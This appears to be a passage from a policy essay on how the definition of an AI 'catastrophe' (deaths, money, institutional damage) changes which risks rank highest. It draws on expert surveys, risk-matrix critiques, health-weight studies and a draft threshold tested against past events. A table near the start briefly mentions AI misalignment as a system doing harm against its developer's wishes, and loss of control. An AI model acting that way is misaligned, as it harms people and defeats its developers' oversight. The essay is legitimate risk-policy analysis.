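Changing which harms count can remove a risk from the ranking altogether. California's threshold, for example, roughly covers only deaths and property damage from a single incident. Nobody can recalculate the survey's percentages for such a threshold, because they combine all kinds of harm, but the survey's descriptions of the risks still show which ones could meet it.

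| Risk | How it could pass |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Through an attack |
| Dangerous capabilities | Through an attack, an accident or a loss of control |
| AI misalignment | Through a system that does harm against its developer's wishes |
| Competitive dynamics | Only through another risk, such as an unsafe system that a company released in a hurry |
| False information | Rarely, because the harm is usually spread over many people and decisions |
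| Power centralisation | Only if it leads to violence |
| Inequality and unemployment | Hardly ever, because lost wages build up slowly and are not property damage |
| Environmental harm | Hardly ever, because damage from energy use builds up over years |

Three of the five risks that stayed above 10 percent even with mitigations would almost disappear under this narrow threshold: power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. After weapons and power centralisation, the experts most often chose disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1 percent), then the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 percent each). Of these, only weapons and dangerous capabilities fit the threshold well, so the others would shrink too.

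A law on AI safety could reasonably leave such risks to other laws. Saeri and colleagues argue that the forces behind several of the persistent risks, such as economies of scale in computing, are matters for competition policy and labour protection more than for a developer's safety team. But it would be a mistake to use the same threshold to divide a government's whole budget for AI risk, because power centralisation would then get almost nothing.

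Counting institutional damage could change which risk ranks first. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of eight large democracies, including the United States, Germany and India, will become authoritarian by 2040. That is five times the chance the experts gave, on the same assumption, to AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. If two democracies becoming authoritarian counted as a catastrophe, that risk would probably rank first. But the question didn't require AI to cause the changes, and without the assumption of rapid progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same.

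### A low money level favours economic risks

In an either-or threshold, setting the money level low relative to the death level makes it easier for costly but rarely fatal risks to qualify. Suppose that fraud kills nobody but, over five years, has a 10 percent chance of costing more than $100 billion and a 0.1 percent chance of costing more than $14.2 trillion. Over the same period, a pandemic has a 6 percent chance of killing more than 7,000 people and a 3 percent chance of killing more than a million, along with a 5 percent chance of costing more than $100 billion and a 1 percent chance of costing more than $14.2 trillion. In this example, deadlier pandemics always cost more.

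| Either-or threshold | Fraud | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths or $100 billion | 10% | 5% |
| 7,000 deaths or $100 billion | 10% | 6% |
| 1 million deaths or $14.2 trillion | 0.1% | 3% |

Fraud ranks first in the top row, which uses the survey's levels. The other two rows both set the money level equal to the death level at the US government's $14.2 million per death, but the risks rank in opposite orders in the two rows. Lowering the death level adds few pandemics, because most that kill more than 7,000 people already pass the money level. Raising the money level removes nearly all the fraud. The ranking therefore depends on how high the two levels are, even when the exchange rate between them is sensible.

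The money level can determine whether cybercrime counts as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. Even with slow AI progress, the median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If losses rise steadily between those years, they will total more than $100 billion by the end of 2029. Not all of this crime involves AI, and little of it kills anyone, but it could pass the survey's money level if losses are added up over the full five years.

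The institute's question about a smaller AI event has the opposite bias. It uses the same $100 billion but sets the death threshold at 50, so an AI error that caused a train crash that killed 60 people would count, while a cyberattack that cost $90 billion and killed nobody would not. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the same crash would be two levels below catastrophic. The institute's forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents came next, tied with the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Transport accidents would be unlikely to rank that high if the threshold were a million deaths.

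People who see only the final percentages may not realise that financial losses count towards them. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the survey as finding a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions". The experts' 21 percent also included outcomes with $100 billion of losses and no deaths, so their estimate for deaths alone was probably lower.

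### How broad severity bands reverse an order

Many organisations rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid that plots bands of likelihood against bands of severity. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such a grid can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

Suppose a matrix has one likelihood band from 1 to 10 percent and another from 10 to 50 percent, and uses the survey's "severe" level (about 100 to 1 million deaths). An epidemic has a 9 percent chance of killing 900,000 people, and a dam failure has an 11 percent chance of killing 150. Both are "severe", but the matrix ranks the dam failure first because it is in the higher likelihood band. The epidemic's expected death toll is 81,000, about 4,900 times the dam failure's 16.5.

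Cox found that risk matrices do worst when the more severe risks are also less likely, and that they can then do worse than choosing at random. Disasters usually follow this pattern, so a matrix is least reliable for the kind of comparison that a catastrophe threshold requires.

The survey had no likelihood bands, but its broad severity bands cause a similar problem. A risk certain to kill 150 people would have a mean severity of 4. A risk with an even chance of killing 900,000 people or doing no harm would kill 3,000 times as many on average, but its mean severity would be only 2.5. Both would have zero chance of catastrophe, so neither of the survey's rankings would put the deadlier risk first.

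Narrower bands make such errors smaller. The Dutch classes would put 150 deaths in class C and 900,000 in class E. But the top class has no upper limit, so 20,000 deaths and 2 million deaths get the same rating. A legislature that worries mainly about the largest disasters needs either more classes at the top or numerical estimates of deaths.

### When a ranking is stable

If one risk is more likely than another to pass every level of harm, their exceedance curves never cross, and the first risk ranks higher at every threshold. It also gets a higher average score under any system that gives more severe events higher scores. In the survey, the order of dangerous capabilities and false information depends on the threshold. Dangerous capabilities has a much higher chance of catastrophe but a lower average chance of passing the other three thresholds, so false information must be ahead on at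 least one of them.

When a threshold covers several kinds of harm, comparing risks on each kind separately may not show which ranks highest, because the ranking also depends on whether the harms occur together. Suppose a flood has a 10 percent chance of passing both the death level and the money level, and no chance of passing only one. A group of attackers has an 8 percent chance of causing a massacre that passes only the death level and an 8 percent chance of carrying out a financial attack that passes only the money level, but they won't do both. The flood is more likely to pass each level, but the attackers have a 16 percent chance of passing one or the other, so they rank first if passing either level is enough. If a risk must pass both levels, the flood ranks first, with a 10 percent chance against zero for the attackers.

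Under a stricter test, one risk ranks above another only if an analyst can match every harmful outcome of the lower-ranked risk with an equally likely outcome of the higher-ranked risk that is at least as bad on every dimension. A pair of risks that passes keeps the same order under any either-or threshold, all-of threshold or combined index that treats more harm as worse. The flood fails the test because it has only a 10 percent chance of doing any harm, compared with 16 percent for the attackers.

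Few real pairs of risks will keep the same order at every possible threshold, but a ranking can still be stable over the range that people are considering. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters rated nuclear weapons a far greater risk than non-anthropogenic disasters, which are those that humans don't cause, such as asteroid strikes. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent for nuclear weapons and 0.05 percent for non-anthropogenic disasters, and the chance of extinction at 0.074 percent and 0.0043 percent. They also ranked nuclear weapons higher at both thresholds for 2030 and 2050.

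That order holds at both of those levels, but it would not hold at 1,000 deaths. Superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030. Earthquakes alone have killed more than 1,000 people in a single event several times in the past decade.

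## Who should set the threshold, and how?

Legislatures should probably set catastrophe thresholds, after asking the public which harms are worse and experts which harms a model could cause. Legislatures now bargain over the levels, AI developers decide which capabilities could lead to harm at those levels, and research teams write their own scales for surveys. None of them seems to have tested whether people think the chosen levels of deaths, financial loss and institutional damage are equally bad. Health researchers have run a similar test on 220 states of ill health, and people in different countries mostly agreed on how to rank them but not always on the numbers assigned to them.

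### Who sets thresholds now

Elected legislatures have the best claim to set a threshold that carries legal duties, because voters can remove legislators who choose badly. But bargaining among legislators can produce a number that nobody has to defend. California's legislature gave no reason for setting its threshold at 50 people, and New York and Illinois copied it.

The yearly review in California's SB 53 will not fill this gap, because it leaves out the definition of "catastrophic risk". According to the law's text in AGORA, the state department that runs the review must consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and whether outsiders can verify who the law covers. The same process would also work for setting a level of harm, so the legislature could add the definition to the review.

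Developers also influence California's threshold, even though its numbers are fixed. SB 53 leaves each large developer to define the capability thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature decided that more than 50 casualties would be a catastrophe, but each company decides what level of capability in virology, for example, would allow a model to cause one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports relying on companies because they hold much of the technical expertise, as long as government bodies check their claims. The danger is that a company saves money whenever it concludes that a model is not yet dangerous.

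Survey designers have less to gain from a particular answer, and they can test their wording in advance. Saeri and colleagues published all their data, so anyone can check their results. Their funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the survey's design but did not influence the data collection, analysis or reporting. Still, nobody elected the team, and its choice of a $100 billion threshold shaped headlines about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

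The public has a strong claim because it would suffer most of the harm. The experts in that survey judged AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with them. People don't need technical knowledge to judge whether a cancelled election is worse than 50 deaths. The usual objection, that most people know too little about AI, is a good reason not to ask them whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

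*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts who should set thresholds. Scores run from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments later | −1.03 |
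| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts were thinking of limits on computing power, capabilities and risk, as well as levels of harm. Panels were an easy option to support because the question described them as including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. It didn't specify how a panel would settle a disagreement. The experts' opposition to companies setting thresholds alone is more informative. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can affect the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44). They scored public input lower (0.66) than input from researchers (1.43) or companies (1.12).

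### What risk will the public accept?

Surveys have mostly asked the public how much risk of catastrophe they would accept, not how bad an event must be to count as one. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians. Eighty percent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Half would refuse even a 1 percent risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Only 23 percent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

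These answers suggest that many people want the risk to be very low, but they are hard to turn into a rule without a definition of catastrophe. To solve climate change, most people would probably accept a 1 percent chance of an accident that kills 50 people, which is half a death on average. Far fewer would probably accept a 1 percent chance of human extinction.

Opinions about AI can also change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 percent to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the topic, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered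 theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to come, so the figures are weak evidence about the wider public. They also cover only how likely people think a disaster is, and views about which disasters are worse may be steadier.

### How 30,000 people compared 220 health states

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world loses to each illness and injury, so it has to compare deafness with back pain, and both with death. It does this with disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. According to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a panel of public health experts assigned the first weights in the early 1990s, and a small group of health professionals revised them in 1996. Critics objected that a few professionals were making judgements for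 the whole world.

For the 2010 edition, *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) instead surveyed 13,902 members of the public in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Each question briefly described two imaginary people with different health problems and asked which was healthier. People in the household surveys answered 15 of these questions, with the pairs chosen at random.

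The researchers used a probit model to infer scores from people's choices, so nobody had to give a number. In this model, the share of people who choose one state over another depends on the gap between the two states' scores. A gap of zero means an even split, a gap of 0.5 means that 69 percent choose the healthier state, and a gap of 1 means that 84 percent do.

These scores show the order of the health states and the distances between them, but not how close any of them is to death. To measure that, the researchers asked some of the online respondents to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. If preventing 2,000 cases of a lifelong illness seems as valuable as saving 1,000 lives, the illness has a weight of 0.5.

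Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. This is good evidence that people in very different places rank health problems similarly, but weaker evidence that they agree on how bad each problem is compared with death. Only online respondents answered questions about the comparison with death, and 93 percent of the online sample had been through higher education.

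Later surveys found larger differences in the weights themselves. In Japan, *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* compared the answers of 37,318 people with the global weights. The correlation was high, but 55 of 226 weights differed by more than a factor of two. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* gives complete hearing loss a weight of 0.669, about 20 times the 2010 global figure of 0.033.

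The wording of the question can affect the answers as much as the respondents' country does. *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health* reports that the weight for blindness fell from 0.600 in 1994 to 0.195 in the 2010 study, which made cataracts look much less important worldwide. *The Peter Watson Memorial Lecture* attributes the fall to asking who was "less healthy" instead of who was "more disabled". Many people answered that the blind are perfectly healthy and just can't see. The World Health Organization later settled on 0.338.

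A very large sample doesn't solve such problems. Hampton, Haigh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Letter to the editor* that complete hearing loss came out as less bad than severe hearing loss in a Chinese survey of 468,541 people.

A catastrophe survey could use the same simple questions, but the comparisons would be harder. All 220 states are losses of health to one person, whereas a cancelled election and a mass killing are different kinds of harm to different numbers of people. Respondents might also answer "Which is worse?" and "Which should the government try harder to prevent?" differently, so researchers should try both.

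### Ranking risks by discussion

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a slower method that lets people discuss their answers. Staff first describe each risk on a short sheet that always covers the same points, such as expected deaths, the worst case and how well scientists understand the risk. Participants rank the risks alone, discuss them in a group and then rank them again. They also say how much each point matters to them. The researchers use those weights to calculate another ranking, and participants can see where it differs from their own.

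The researchers tried the method with 218 risk managers, who ranked dangers to pupils at an imaginary school. Individuals and groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which points mattered most. Agreement was lower for risks whose outcomes varied widely, which is a concern because catastrophes are such risks. RAND researchers later used the method to compare ten threats to US homeland security, including natural disasters, accidents and terrorist attacks.

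Discussion gives people time to notice that their answers conflict, but it is expensive and only small groups can take part. A sensible compromise is to survey thousands of people with paired comparisons, then have a few groups discuss the pairs that respondents disagreed on most.

### The Berkeley recommendations

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2025) offers the most detailed advice so far on setting limits for AI. It recommends that governments decide how much harm is acceptable and that developers show their models stay below that level. It argues that industry can't do this alone, because companies and the public will accept different levels of risk.

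The team's first draft covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. After two workshops with people from universities, companies, civil society and government, the team added slower harms such as discrimination and mass unemployment. The choice of participants can therefore affect which harms count, as well as where the thresholds are set.

Raman and colleagues recommend a separate graded scale for each kind of harm, with bands such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths. They don't say which band of deaths matches which band of money, so a legislature that followed their advice would still have to decide how the scales line up. They also list damage to democratic processes among their concerns, but the limits they propose on manipulation refer to fraud and to misinformation that causes "immediate severe harms". A campaign that slowly discredited a country's courts might never reach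 such a limit.

They also advise leaving a margin of safety and aiming for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". A margin makes sense for a legal duty. If estimates of deaths could be three times too low, a law meant to cover events with 150 deaths could start at 50. In a forecasting survey, the same margin would only make it less clear what the forecasters were estimating.

More recent work has moved away from a single limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes indicators that officials can monitor as attacks change. These indicators help officials decide when to act, but they don't define how much harm would be catastrophic.

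### A procedure for a three-part threshold

Suppose a legislature appoints a panel to draft a threshold covering deaths, money and institutional damage. The panel should first write down what the threshold is for. In this example, developers must assess the risk of any event above the threshold and publish their safeguards against it. The threshold can be fairly low, since nobody will halt a model just because such a risk exists.

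Next, the panel chooses its harm dimensions. Each should be a harm that the law is meant to prevent and that officials can verify, and no two should count the same loss. This panel picks casualties, economic losses and the failure of national elections.

It then writes the anchors. "The government cancels a national election and holds no replacement for six months" is a much better anchor than "democratic collapse", which is too vague. Salomon and colleagues kept the descriptions in their household surveys to 35 words or fewer and tested them in focus groups.

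Now the panel can ask the public whether the anchors are equally bad. It surveys 2,000 people, and each compares the cancelled election with one of five death tolls. These answers are invented:

| Deaths in the other event | Share who say the cancelled election is worse |
|---|---|
| 10 | 88% |
| 50 | 79% |
| 200 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 46% |
| 5,000 | 27% |

The public would be evenly split on whether the cancelled election is worse than about 700 deaths. The panel doesn't need that figure to be exact, because most people think the cancelled election is worse than 50 deaths. The panel should also let people answer that they can't compare the two events, and publish how many give that answer. An even split could mean that most people find the choice difficult, or that two groups hold firm and opposite views.

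### An illustrative draft

The panel might then propose the following threshold, which is only an illustration. The law would also need a test of whether an AI model contributed to the harm.

An event is catastrophic if, within 12 months and from one root cause, it meets either condition:

- Casualties and economic losses add up to at least $1 billion, counting $14.2 million for each death and $1.42 million for each serious injury.
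- A national election is cancelled, annulled or made impossible for at least a tenth of registered voters, and no valid replacement takes place within six months.

The panel should test the draft on past events before adopting it. Members should first write down which events they think should meet the threshold, or they may adjust their opinions to fit the results. None of the events in the table was an AI catastrophe, so they test only the levels of harm.

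| Event | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Passes |
| Attack on Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.55 billion | Passes |
| Attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, 2025 | $360 million to $590 million | Fails |
| Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | At least 13 deaths and about 50 severe injuries, or $256 million before economic losses | Fails, unless economic losses were above $744 million |
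| Romania's annulled election, 2024 | Replacement held within six months | Fails |
| Ukraine's postponed election, 2024 | No replacement within six months | Passes |

The Ukraine result is less of a problem than it looks, because Russia's invasion caused the postponement and the law's test of whether a model contributed would exclude it. The Tokyo result is a real problem, because many people would be surprised by a threshold that includes a faulty software update but may exclude a nerve gas attack on a crowded subway.

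The panel can vary the weights to see what would bring the Tokyo attack over the threshold. Counting each severe injury as a full death raises the attack's total to $895 million, which is still too low. Lowering the threshold to $250 million would include it, but also the attacks on the two British retailers. Raising the value of a death to $56 million, while still counting an injury as a tenth of a death, would include the Tokyo attack but not the retail attacks. However, $56 million is about four times the official US value, and 18 deaths alone would then meet the threshold. The panel has to choose among these results and give its reasons. It should also check whether the change alters which AI risks rank highest.

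Whatever it chooses, it should publish each event's deaths, injuries, losses and lost votes separately, next to the verdict. A reader who disagrees with $14.2 million can then recalculate the total using a different figure. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues would probably approve, since they favoured different thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

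The draft's weakest point is its second condition, which covers only elections. Hungary kept holding national elections while its score on V-Dem's liberal index fell by 0.45, so no part of that decline would have met the condition. A developer could comply with this law without checking whether its models were helping a government take over the courts.
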